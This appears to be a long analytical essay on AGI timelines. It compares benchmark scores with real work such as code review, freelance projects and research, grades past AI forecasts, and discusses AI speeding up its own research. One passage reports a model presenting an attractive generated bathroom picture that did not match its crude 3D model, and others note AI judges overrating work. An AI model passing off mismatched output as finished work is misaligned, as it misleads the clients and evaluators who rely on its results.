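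The delay applies to a forecast if the forecaster predicted when AI would have one capacity, such as writing code, and used that date for all the others. If her median of 2035 is instead for AI that can do the whole job, she has already allowed for the last capacity to arrive, and adding nine years would count the delay twice.

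## Does AI do worse on complex real work than on tests?

If AI lacks some of the capacities that work requires, it should do worse on real projects, which need many of those capacities together, than on tests that need only a few. There is good evidence that it does. But as with messy tasks, a steady gap would delay a milestone much less than slower improvement on real projects would, and evidence of slower improvement is harder to find.

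### Code that passes its tests

Software allows the cleanest comparison, because automated tests and people can judge the same code. For METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent running on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks had taken the projects' maintainers 1.3 hours on average. The agent's code passed all the maintainers' tests in 38% of its attempts. METR staff then reviewed 15 of its submissions by hand and found none that a project could have accepted without changes.

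Four of those 15 had passed the tests, and the reviewers estimated that a person would need about 26 minutes to fix each one. Most of the faults were mundane, such as missing documentation, untidy formatting and too few new tests. But every submission had at least three of the five kinds of fault the reviewers looked for, and a project accepts code only when none remains. An agent can therefore get the hardest part right and still fail every time, much as in the O-ring model.

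The sample was small, and the reviewers didn't run the projects. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) improved on both. SWE-bench Verified is a popular test in which AI fixes real bugs and a program checks the fixes. Four maintainers from three of the projects in the test reviewed 296 AI-written fixes without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. The fixes came from five models dating from mid-2024 to September 2025, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5.

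Maintainers are also inconsistent. They reviewed 47 human-written fixes that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68%. METR therefore divided each AI model's approval rate by 68%, so a model with a 34% approval rate would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers' scores averaged 24 percentage points below the automatic ones, and the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI fixes that passed the tests.

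Some of the rejected fixes broke other code or didn't solve the problem, while others were just badly written. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, the share of acceptable fixes barely rose, but many more of the rejected ones failed only on code quality, which is progress that a simple pass rate doesn't measure.

The gap can't all be attributed to a lack of ability, because a human programmer usually gets comments from the maintainer and tries again, whereas each AI had one attempt. METR thinks better instructions could remove many of the faults. It hasn't repeated the comparison with the much stronger models of 2026, so the current size of the gap is unknown.

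### Do programmers get more done?

Another way to test AI on real work is to give it to people and measure how long they take. METR did this in a trial in early 2025. Sixteen experienced developers worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. When AI was allowed, most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The developers took 19% longer on tasks where they could use AI.

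The result surprised METR, partly because Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of about an hour and many of the tasks took about that long. METR suspects that some of the discrepancy arises because the tests were scored automatically, while the developers had to produce code their projects would accept. The developers' familiarity with the code probably mattered too, because someone who already knows where a bug is has less to gain from help.

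Newer tools changed the result. METR began a second trial in August 2025 and reported in February 2026 that developers from the first trial finished tasks about 18% faster with AI, and new recruits about 4% faster. Both estimates were consistent with no speed-up, but METR thought they were probably too low because many developers had held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. AI is likely to help most on those tasks, so leaving them out would lower the measured speed-up.

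METR also surveyed 349 technical workers, including engineers, researchers, academics and founders, between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Questions about the value of their work produced lower medians, between 1.4 and 2 times. Speed can increase more than value because people use AI for tasks they wouldn't otherwise have bothered with. For example, a researcher might build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week, even though it doesn't matter much to her project.

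On one question about value, the median respondent remembered a 1.3-fold gain for March 2025, reported a twofold gain for March 2026 and expected a 2.5-fold gain a year later. There are good reasons to discount these figures. In the first trial, developers overestimated how much time AI saved them by about 40 percentage points, and most survey respondents had no measurement to check their estimates against. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to reply. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more measures of value. METR could inspect public work from two of them and was confident that both had exaggerated. METR's staff, who know about the first trial, reported the smallest gains of any group.

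Finished software gives a less subjective measure. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026).

This can happen even if nothing is wrong with the AI's code. Suppose that writing code is 36% of the work behind a release, and AI makes that part 2.8 times as fast. Each release then takes 0.64 + 0.36 ÷ 2.8, or about 77%, of the time it took before, so the same team can make 30% more releases. The remaining work might include deciding what to build, reviewing the code and dealing with users. Some of the extra activity may also be of low value, like the dashboard. Downloads depend partly on how much software people want, which AI doesn't change.

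The gap between activity and releases is therefore good evidence that coding tests exaggerate AI's economic effect. It is weaker evidence of what AI can't do, because a team may keep people in charge of a step that AI could perform.

### Paid freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index tests how well AI does freelance projects without human help. The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, and the data company Scale AI built it from 240 paid projects that freelancers had completed on the website Upwork. Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* gives a median price of $200 and a median working time of 11.5 hours. The projects include architectural drawings, animated advertisements, sound effects and data analysis. An AI receives the client's brief and files, and human evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least equal to the freelancer's.

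At the launch in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, passed on 2.5% of projects, or about six of the 240. AI models were already doing very well on tests of mathematics and programming by then. Evaluators judged the work too poor in quality in 46% of the failed projects and incomplete in 36%. In about 15%, the work was inconsistent; for example, a house's design changed from one view to the next.

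The gap has narrowed quickly. In the ranking of 10 November 2026, reported by the Dutch news site Welingelichte Kringen in *AI maakt nu 41 procent van echte freelanceklussen af* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 passed on 41.3% of projects, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 21.3% and GPT-6 Astra with 20.8%. The best results were in audio, images, reports and finding data. The hardest projects were those with many files that must agree with one another, such as a building plan or a 3D model that has to look right from every side. The complexity argument would predict this, because one decision in such projects affects many others.

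The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, published in July when the record was 15.8%, explains why people still judge the work. The center had built an AI judge and adjusted it until it agreed with human evaluators about earlier models, which had passed on 3.3% of projects. The AI judge then accepted 17.9% of the work of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, while the evaluators accepted 6.3%. For Claude Opus 4.8, the figures were 18.8% and 8.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom that didn't match its crude 3D model. To catch this, a judge has to inspect the 3D model in design software, which is the sort of work that AI still does badly.

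A forecaster who relied on the automatic judge would have thought these models were two or three times as good as they were. But the judge ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it could still help someone tell which of two systems is better.

The Center for AI Safety also found that models did no worse on projects in the index that had taken the freelancer longer, and perhaps did slightly better. Transcribing a piece of music takes a professional little time, but the models couldn't do it, while they could finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours. This supports the sceptics' complaint that a time horizon can't measure every kind of difficulty, and it also means that a long project isn't necessarily out of reach.

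Some of the improvement came from changes in how the models were run. Agents had a budget of $30 per project at launch. By July most had $50, and Claude Fable 5 had $150. They could run for up to 24 hours, and a second AI criticised each piece of work so that the first could revise it. The published scores don't separate the effects of these changes from the effects of better models. The distinction matters little for forecasting what companies can automate, because a company could use the same setup.

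Even a score of 100% would leave much remote work untested, because the index excludes projects that require talking to the client or waiting months to see whether the work succeeded. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, a review for Epoch AI, Brand and Burnham (2026) object that its tasks are also well defined and relatively self-contained, so high scores wouldn't show that AI could take over a whole profession. They still expect progress on the index to go together with real usefulness.

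### Long workflows and open-ended research

Several other evaluations test whether an agent can finish a long piece of work. *OSWorld 2.0* contains 108 workflows on an ordinary computer, and the median workflow takes a person about 1.6 hours, according to *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026). The agent has to move information between programs, consult earlier records and adapt when something changes partway through (*OSWorld 2.0*, 2026). Common failures include forgetting a constraint, losing information collected earlier and not checking the finished work.

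The test has two scores that are easy to confuse. *RSIAgent* (2026) defines the partial score as the average share of credit the agent earns on each task, and the binary score as the percentage of tasks on which it earns full credit. If an agent earns 80% of the credit on each of ten tasks, its partial score is 80% and its binary score is zero. If it earns full credit on eight tasks and none on the other two, both scores are 80%.

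The binary score is the better guide to whether AI can replace a worker, because someone has to finish whatever the agent leaves undone. The partial score is a better guide to how much an agent could help. If partial scores rose for several generations of models while binary scores stayed low, it would suggest that one persistent weakness was keeping agents from completing work they otherwise did well. Scores may also cover different tasks. *RSIAgent*, for instance, uses an 82-task subset that runs offline, so its results aren't comparable with scores on all 108.

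Research is harder to score, since nobody has the correct answer in advance. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, one of the main AI conferences. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A further run on one of the papers with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same outcome.

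We would expect this if research taste lags behind coding, and it is a better test of a Superhuman AI Researcher than any set of bugs to fix. But two papers are too few to show how often agents fail, and both models predate the autumn 2026 releases. The best score on the Remote Labor Index is now five times that of Claude Opus 4.8, so the research result may no longer hold.

### Learning in unfamiliar settings

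ARC-AGI-3 uses unfamiliar games to isolate one of the abilities sceptics mention most often, learning how something new works. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, the best score by a leading model was 0.50% when the test came out in March 2026. Claude Opus 5 scored 30% in July and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September, so most of the gap between models and people closed within six months.

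The foundation treats Astra's 62.7%, obtained with its standard software, as the fair figure for comparing models from different companies. Astra scored 99.9% with extra help in keeping track of its reasoning, which counts against the idea that AI of this kind can't learn in a new setting at all. But the foundation obtained both scores on the same day with the same model, so the difference isn't improvement over time, and comparing the 99.9% with the scores of models that ran without such help would be unfair. Astra scored 20.8% on the freelance projects, which shows how little success at the games reveals about other work.

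### Does AI improve more slowly on complex work?

Even a large gap between test results and performance on real work can delay a milestone by only months, if the gap stays steady. Suppose an agent's code passes the tests on 70% of tasks but maintainers accept it on only 46%, a gap of 24 points, which is METR's average. On the S-shaped curve that METR uses for time horizons, with β equal to 1, the agent would need a horizon 2.7 times as long before maintainers accepted 70%. If the horizon doubles every four months, that takes about six months. In the 2025 review, none of the 15 submissions was acceptable, which suggests a longer wait for large projects with strict standards.

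A delay of decades would be justified only if AI improved much more slowly on complex work than on tests. METR's comparison of fixes offers some evidence of slower improvement. The maintainers' scores rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the automatic scores (standard error 5.5), which METR calls only suggestive. For just the models that were the best available at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points (standard error 12.1). In scikit-learn, one of the three projects, the maintainers' scores rose faster than the automatic ones.

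Percentage points can also mislead, because scores move slowly near zero and near 100%. Suppose the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) triple every year on both measures, and the maintainers' score is always two years behind the automatic score. In the year the automatic score rises from 50% to 75%, the maintainers' score rises from 10% to 25%. It gains ten points less, although it is still two years behind.

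Odds therefore give a fairer picture of the Remote Labor Index, which started close to zero.

| Best published result | Model | Projects passed | Odds of success, compared with launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 1 |
| First half of 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 1.7 times |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 7 times |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 27 times |

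If β is again 1, the odds of completing a given task on METR's curve grow in proportion to the time horizon. A horizon that doubled every four months would have multiplied those odds by about nine over the same period. The freelance projects are messier than METR's tasks, but the odds of completing them grew about three times as much.

This comparison is rough. METR's curve assumes that longer tasks are harder, which isn't true of the freelance projects, and the bigger budgets account for some of the gain. Much of the rise also depends on one model, Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released the day before the November ranking. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists vision among the improvements, which may have helped with projects that involve inspecting images. Without Fable 5.2, the best score would be 21.3% and the odds would have grown about 11-fold.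 That is still about what one would expect if AI were improving as fast at freelance work as at METR's tasks.

The Center for AI Safety said the score was doubling every three months and suggested that AI might soon do all remote work faster and more cheaply than people. Welingelichte Kringen points out that a score of 41.3% can double only once more before it reaches its limit. The remaining projects may also be harder than the ones AI can already do, which would slow progress.

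A much larger study covers simpler office work. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, chose more than 6,000 tasks from the US Department of Labor's descriptions of occupations and collected over 60,000 evaluations of AI's performance from experienced workers. They found that AI mostly improved gradually across many kinds of task, rather than in sudden jumps on a few. But they included only text-based tasks that a language model could attempt, which leaves out much of the work where AI is most likely to be making little progress.

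The developer trials and METR's survey also suggest that AI is getting better at real work, but neither can give a reliable rate of improvement. The trials were run at only two dates, and developers' refusal to work without AI distorted the second result. The survey's figure for 2025 depends on people's memories.

For a forecast made in late 2026 to move from late 2030 to late 2050, AI would have to improve at complex work a sixth as fast as at simpler tasks, taking 24 years to make four years' worth of progress. Results on freelance projects and unfamiliar games show no difference that large, and even METR's evidence of slower progress doesn't clearly support one.

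The possibility remains open for work that none of these series measures, such as running a clinical trial, where an AI would have to work with the same people for years and learn from what happened. Researchers could start to test this by letting the clients in the Remote Labor Index change their minds halfway through a project, and by judging the results several months later.

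## Have recent forecasts been too fast or too slow?

We can already check some forecasts of AI test scores, revenue and jobs because their dates have passed, unlike a forecast that AGI will arrive in 2035. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reviewed 18 months of these shorter-term forecasts, including his own. He found that superforecasters and the public had greatly underestimated progress, AI experts had underestimated it less, and leaders of AI companies had slightly overestimated it. By contrast, Jessica Taylor, in *2025 in AI predictions*, found that most of the predictions about 2025 that she evaluated had overestimated AI.

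The two reviews cover different kinds of forecast. Todd mostly looks at panels' typical answers to fixed numerical questions. Taylor collects notable public claims, and she warns that the people who make them tend to expect a lot from AI. Such a list also misses most errors made by expecting too little, because people who never imagined an advance usually made no dated claim about it.

### The record since 2020

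The table includes both kinds of forecast. Besides the two reviews, it uses AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) and Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, which scores 421 people who answered an online survey by the group AI Digest. Figures for the scenario *AI 2027* come from Todd and from its team's own assessment, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026). Annualised revenue is what a company would take in over a full year at its current rate of income.

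| Forecaster | Date | Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contest forecasters | August 2021 | Best score on MATH, June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| Tournament superforecasters | 2022 | AI reaches Mathematical Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% chance | Yes, July 2025 |
| Tournament AI experts | 2022 | Same question | 8.6% chance | Yes, July 2025 |
| Elon Musk | 2024 | AI smarter than any single person in 2025 | "Probably" | No |
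| AI Impacts survey | December 2024 | AI solves a major open mathematics problem | About 2054 | Claimed September 2026, unverified |
| AI Digest respondents | Start of 2025 | SWE-bench Verified, end of 2025 | 88% | 80.9% |
| AI Digest respondents | Start of 2025 | Cybench (computer security), end of 2025 | 62% | 82% |
| AI Digest respondents | Start of 2025 | Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
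| Sam Altman | January 2025 | AI agents join the workforce in 2025 | "May" happen | Graded a miss |
| Dario Amodei | March 2025 | AI writes 90% of code within three to six months | Yes | No |
| *AI 2027* | April 2025 | SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| *AI 2027* | April 2025 | Leading AI company's annualised revenue, September 2026 | $38 billion | About $65 billion |
| Gary Marcus | 2025 | One system solves more than four of ten hard tasks by the end of 2025 | No | No |
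| Forecasting Research Institute panel | 2025 | FrontierMath, end of 2026 | Mostly under 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Forecasting Research Institute panel | 2025 | LiveCodeBench Pro, end of 2026 | Average under 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Forecasting Research Institute panel | By spring 2026 | METR's 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | About 3 hours | Reached in April 2026 |

### Mathematics

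Forecasters underestimated progress most in mathematics. In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt organised a contest in which forecasters predicted scores on MATH, a set of problems from school mathematics competitions. The best system at the time scored 6.9%, and the forecasters expected no system to pass 50% until 2025. Google's Minerva passed 50% in 2022. They slightly overestimated how well image classifiers would handle pictures deliberately altered to fool them.

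A year later, participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's existential-risk tournament thought there was little chance that an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think then solved five of the six problems in 2025, scoring 35 points out of 42, the threshold for gold that year. AI Forecast Ledger counts this as a hit for Yudkowsky, who had a bet on it with Christiano. That is generous, since Yudkowsky had committed only to a probability of at least 16%, against Christiano's 8%.

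The institute's current panel made a similar error with FrontierMath, a test of very hard problems whose answers a computer can check. Todd, a panellist, forecast a score of 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, which was more optimistic than most. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. The AI Digest respondents, half of whom expected HLMI by 2030, were much more accurate, with a median forecast of 40% for the end of 2025.

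In AI Impacts' 2024 survey, the median researcher expected AI to solve a problem on the scale of a Millennium Prize problem in about 2054. The Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for solving each of the seven Millennium Prize problems. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to one of them, which concerns the Navier–Stokes equations for the flow of fluids. Todd writes that AI "seems to have" solved it, but that nobody has formally validated the result and validation could take several years. The Clay institute waits at least two years after publication before awarding a prize.

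In October OpenAI released 722 more manuscripts from the same unreleased model. Many include proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, although people still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem. According to The Next Web, OpenAI warned that the results without such proofs could contain errors. Even if the Navier–Stokes proof fails, a forecast of 2054 for AI to solve important open problems now looks far too late. Aidan McLau, an enthusiast on Taylor's list, had given a 60% chance that an OpenAI model would solve a Millennium problem in 2025. If the proof holds, a model did so nine months after his deadline and 28 years before the median researcher's forecast.

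### Revenue, jobs and growth

Forecasters also underestimated AI revenue and use at work. The three companies' annualised revenue grew about 4.8-fold in 2025, while many AI Digest respondents had assumed it would grow two- to threefold. Superforecasters on the institute's panel expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion by July. Todd's median forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies by the end of the year may be too high. Most panellists expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but it assisted with 5.7%.

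Todd and most other forecasters were right that AI wouldn't yet have large effects on GDP or employment. In May, Rogelberg (2026) reported in *Sam Altman and Dario Amodei are both walking back their AI jobs* that Altman had admitted being wrong about white-collar work. Amodei also softened his warnings. His best-known warning was that AI could remove half of entry-level office jobs within one to five years of 2025, so it's too early to call it wrong.

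Richard Hanania, in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, argues that people who predicted rapid improvement in AI were clearly right, which makes the lack of disruption more puzzling. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, many economists predicted that this pattern would continue, with far stronger AI by 2030 but GDP, productivity and labour force participation close to their historical trends. Neither those forecasts nor most predictions of upheaval can be scored until 2030.

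### Claims from company leaders and enthusiasts

AI Forecast Ledger had settled five claims by September 2026, and only the one about Olympiad gold came true. The four that failed were Hinton's remark on radiologists and three claims about 2025 by Amodei, Altman and Musk.

Amodei's claim was specific enough to test, and Taylor judged it false "in the relevant sense", because counting lines of code is a poor way to measure how much programming AI does. Altman had written only that agents might join the workforce and change what companies produced, so his statement shouldn't be counted as a failed prediction. Musk didn't say how to test his claim. Taylor judged it mostly false, but added that AI's uneven abilities make it hard to judge.

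Other enthusiasts' forecasts were much less accurate. One predicted that Manus would replace half of all white-collar jobs after six months of improvement, but in October 2025 its work was acceptable on only 2.5% of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. Victor Taelin offered to bet up to $100,000 that his company would have AGI by the end of 2025, but it did not. He defined AGI as an algorithm that could prove theorems in a proof assistant as well as he could. Someone else expected an AI to score 75% on Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult test for AI, but the best score was about 37%.

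Todd suggests that when company leaders predict something within six months, a listener should expect it in six to 18. That correction is modest for a product or a test score but large for distant claims. In January 2025 Amodei said that AI would be better than almost all humans at almost all things by 2026 or 2027, according to Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*. Multiplying the wait until the end of 2027 by one to three gives a range from then to the end of 2033. Todd's rule also comes from narrower claims, so it may underestimate the delay for this one.

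The essay *AGI by 2032 is extremely unlikely* uses Amodei's failed claim about code to argue for later dates. That failure is a good reason to discount Amodei's next deadline, but it doesn't show that the median forecaster expects AI too soon, because the median forecast was too slow on most of the numerical questions in the table.

### Grading *AI 2027*

The AI Futures Project has checked its scenario by calculating how fast AI is progressing relative to it. The scenario starts in April 2025, and in it AI begins automating coding about 21 months later, around January 2027. At 65% of that pace, coding automation would take 21 ÷ 0.65, or about 32 months, and arrive in December 2027. At 75%, it would arrive in August 2027.

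In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated the pace at about 65%. They averaged within categories such as benchmarks and revenue first, so that no category would dominate. Counting every prediction equally gave higher figures, a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which grew mostly on schedule. They also expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, which moved their projected date for coding automation to mid-2028.

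The pace depends on what the team compared. METR's 80% time horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from the model published with the scenario, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve the team had originally drawn, which contained an error. On SWE-bench Verified, the best score rose by 2.5 points, compared with the 13 points predicted in the scenario.

The team also estimates how much AI speeds up research on software, and this figure was far behind the forecast. In a comment on the blog Second Thoughts, a team member called the figure an educated guess and said the low score came mostly from a revised estimate of how much AI was helping in April 2025.

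By August, Lifland and colleagues put the overall pace at 70–90%. Some of the rise from 65% in February reflects new data, but they had also dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025 and the computing predictions for late 2025, and they now scored public and internal research speed-ups separately. The difference between the two figures therefore doesn't measure how much AI progress accelerated.

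Although the scenario was too fast, Todd ranks it among the most accurate forecasts. Its worst misses concerned people and institutions. The team says its biggest error was in predicting public attention to AI, but suspects that it chose a poor measure. AI Digest respondents also overestimated public attention, expecting 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem when only about 0.6% did. The scenario said the Chinese government would merge its companies' AI projects by mid-2026, which hadn't happened. In February, the leading American companies were within about two months of one another, not three to nine months apart as the scenario predicted.

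### Why were so many forecasts too slow?

One cause is expecting that AI will never be able to do what it can't do now. Erdil traces this mistake through several rounds of economic forecasting. In 2013 Carl Frey and Michael Osborne estimated which jobs computers could take over, assuming that a programmer would have to write procedures for every contingency. Neural networks then learned tasks that nobody could write procedures for. By the late 2010s economists were describing AI as a technology that makes prediction cheaper, which fitted the systems of those years but not the ones that write and draw. Andrew Ng's 2016 table of what AI could and couldn't do has no entry for programming, mathematics or answering questions.

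Erdil thinks the economist Daron Acemoglu repeated the mistake in 2024, when he estimated that AI would raise output by about 0.7% over ten years. Acemoglu started with the 20% of work that language models could affect, then assumed that automating 23% of it would be worthwhile and would cut the cost of those tasks by 15%. Erdil considers the estimate reasonable for a slightly better version of the AI of 2024, but he expects new abilities to matter more. Acemoglu's forecast runs to 2034, so it is too early to tell whether Erdil is right.

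Todd made a related mistake about mathematics. He suspected a large gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas, so he gave only a 7% chance that AI would solve a major open problem by the end of 2027. He was applying the argument from missing capacities to a single field, and it made his forecast too slow.

Another cause is that forecasters read test scores as if they rose in a straight line. Todd writes that he hadn't appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as one from 10% to 20%. Suppose a score goes from 2% to about 4% in a year. On a straight line, it would reach 18% after eight years. If the odds of success doubled every year instead, it would reach 84%. Forecasters in the MATH contest allowed for the odds to double in a year, but the odds rose almost 14-fold, so a better curve wouldn't have made their forecasts accurate.

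The third cause looks like a mistake only in hindsight. In early 2025 Todd couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one. Over two years, a one-hour time horizon grows to 11 hours if it doubles every seven months, and to 64 hours if it doubles every four. A forecaster who assumes a doubling time of 5.5 months predicts 21 hours, a third of the horizon reached if the fast trend continues. If progress had returned to the older rate, the same forecast would have been about twice too high.

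### Does accuracy on benchmarks carry over to AGI?

Among the AI Digest respondents, those who expected HLMI by 2030 forecast higher benchmark scores than those who expected it later, but the two groups were about equally accurate. The group with later dates did slightly better, though the difference could easily be chance. Epoch AI points out that people can agree about test scores but disagree about what they mean. For example, Lifland's and Erdil's timelines differ largely because Erdil considers benchmarks a poorer guide to AGI than Lifland does.

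A high score supports an early date only if people who forecast early dates expected it more than others did. The 94% score on FrontierMath is evidence against the late dates of people who thought AI would be bad at mathematics, but only weak evidence against those of people who expected AI to master problems with checkable answers and then fail to run a clinical trial.

The 2022 tournament provides slightly better evidence for early dates. Its superforecasters thought AI was less likely to win Olympiad gold than the experts did, and they expected advanced AI in 2060, while the experts expected it in 2046. But the superforecasters' answers about AGI were unstable. Hadshar reports that they gave about a 21% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2050 that AGI exists, but in a survey afterwards gave only a 13% chance that by 2070 AI would be able to replace human labour cheaply,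 or have a comparable effect.

Naam argues that benchmark-based forecasts have been far too fast about real work. He estimates that AI succeeds on 80% of tasks that take people 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Extrapolating from METR's tests gives a time horizon of almost nine hours, 33 times the OpenAI figure. Allowing for the 5-to-18-fold difference between contractors' and maintainers' times would reduce the discrepancy to a factor of two to seven. Naam also finds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend or *AI 2027* would predict. Five months is a short period, and staff may have given better models harder tasks of the same length, but evidence of this kind could show that benchmark forecasters predicted test results correctly and still expected AGI too early.

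AI revenue is evidence that forecasts have been too slow, because forecasters badly underestimated it and it comes from customers paying for work in real conditions. But revenue can grow very quickly from a few uses, such as coding, even if AI can't take over a whole job.

Allowing extra time for unknown difficulties has helped in at least one case. In 2025, Lifland's model predicted that AI would match the best human programmers by December 2028, but he moved his own median to 2030 in case something was missing from the model. He now thinks 2030 looks more accurate. Members of the *AI 2027* team share the same grades but still forecast different dates. In August, their median dates for an Automated Coder ranged from November 2027 to January 2030, and their 90th-percentile dates ranged from 2030 to 2070.

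Some of the open predictions in Taylor's collection are about work that benchmarks leave out. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel gives 2028 as his median for AI that can do his small business's taxes from start to finish, including finding missing receipts on different websites and emailing people for invoices. Taylor G. Lunt predicts that AI won't substantially speed up software projects by the end of 2027, and that nobody will be able to make a video game of 2025 quality in a month by July 2027.

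## Would AI that speeds up AI research shorten the wait for missing capacities?

A missing capacity that might take people decades to develop could arrive far sooner if AI does much of the research. According to METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, some economic models predict that automating AI research could compress many years of progress at the current rate into months. A forecaster who believes this can agree with sceptics that AI lacks several important capacities and still expect AGI soon. AI would first need only the abilities that AI research requires, and could then help develop the others.

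Faster research shortens only the research part of the wait. Suppose AI that can run clinical trials is ten years away at human speed, with six years of research and four years of waiting for patients' results that the AI can learn from. If AI makes the research 1.7 times as fast, the wait falls to 7.5 years. If it makes it ten times as fast, the wait is still 4.6 years. Getting below four years would require a way for the AI to learn from fewer results or get them sooner.

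### From coding to research taste

The AI Futures Model simulates this feedback, starting with AI that automates coding. Researchers at AI companies write and debug code for their experiments, so AI that codes well lets them run more experiments, up to the limit of the company's computers. This stage ends when AI becomes an Automated Coder. AI then improves at research taste and gets more out of each experiment, until it becomes a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) and the company no longer needs human researchers. Throughout both stages, faster research produces better AI, which speeds up research.

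Research taste, the ability to choose useful experiments, matters most when computing power is scarce. For example, a laboratory might run 100 experiments a month and get useful results from ten. If AI writes the code, the laboratory might run 150 and get 15 useful results, but it would then have no spare chips. If AI also chooses experiments well enough to double the share that are useful, the laboratory would get 30 useful results a month from the same chips.

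The model's central quantity is AI-attributable acceleration, the factor by which AI speeds up overall AI progress. Lifland and colleagues stress that a 1.7-fold acceleration is a much bigger change than employees becoming 1.7 times as productive. Suppose half of normal progress comes from larger training runs, which AI doesn't speed up, and half from better software. For overall progress to be 1.7 times as fast, software has to improve 2.4 times as fast, because 0.5 + 0.5 × 2.4 = 1.7. Researchers also have to wait for experiments, so software progress speeds up by less than the increase in labour. If doubling its pace takes four times as much labour, a 2.4-fold increase takes 2.4², or nearly six times as much.

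### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November 2026, estimates how strong this feedback already is at one company. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, training computation, headcount and the use of AI.

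METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The main evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

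That interval doesn't cover every uncertainty. Other ways of analysing the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and adding models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR offers two explanations for the lower figure. The scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have understated their abilities, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, which would make the lower figure easier to discount.

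The estimate also relies on models that the public can't use. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three of them between July and October. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz says he thinks the internal models rule out a single jump with Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate of progress, though he accepts that someone who looked only at public models could see that pattern. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic's technical document for Claude Haiku 5.5 had put the acceleration at 1.7, and that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models.

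METR is confident that the acceleration didn't come from faster growth in training computation. It guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, though it thinks other factors probably contributed a lot in late 2025. So far AI has mostly assisted people. It can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, but Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" that suggest this could change soon.

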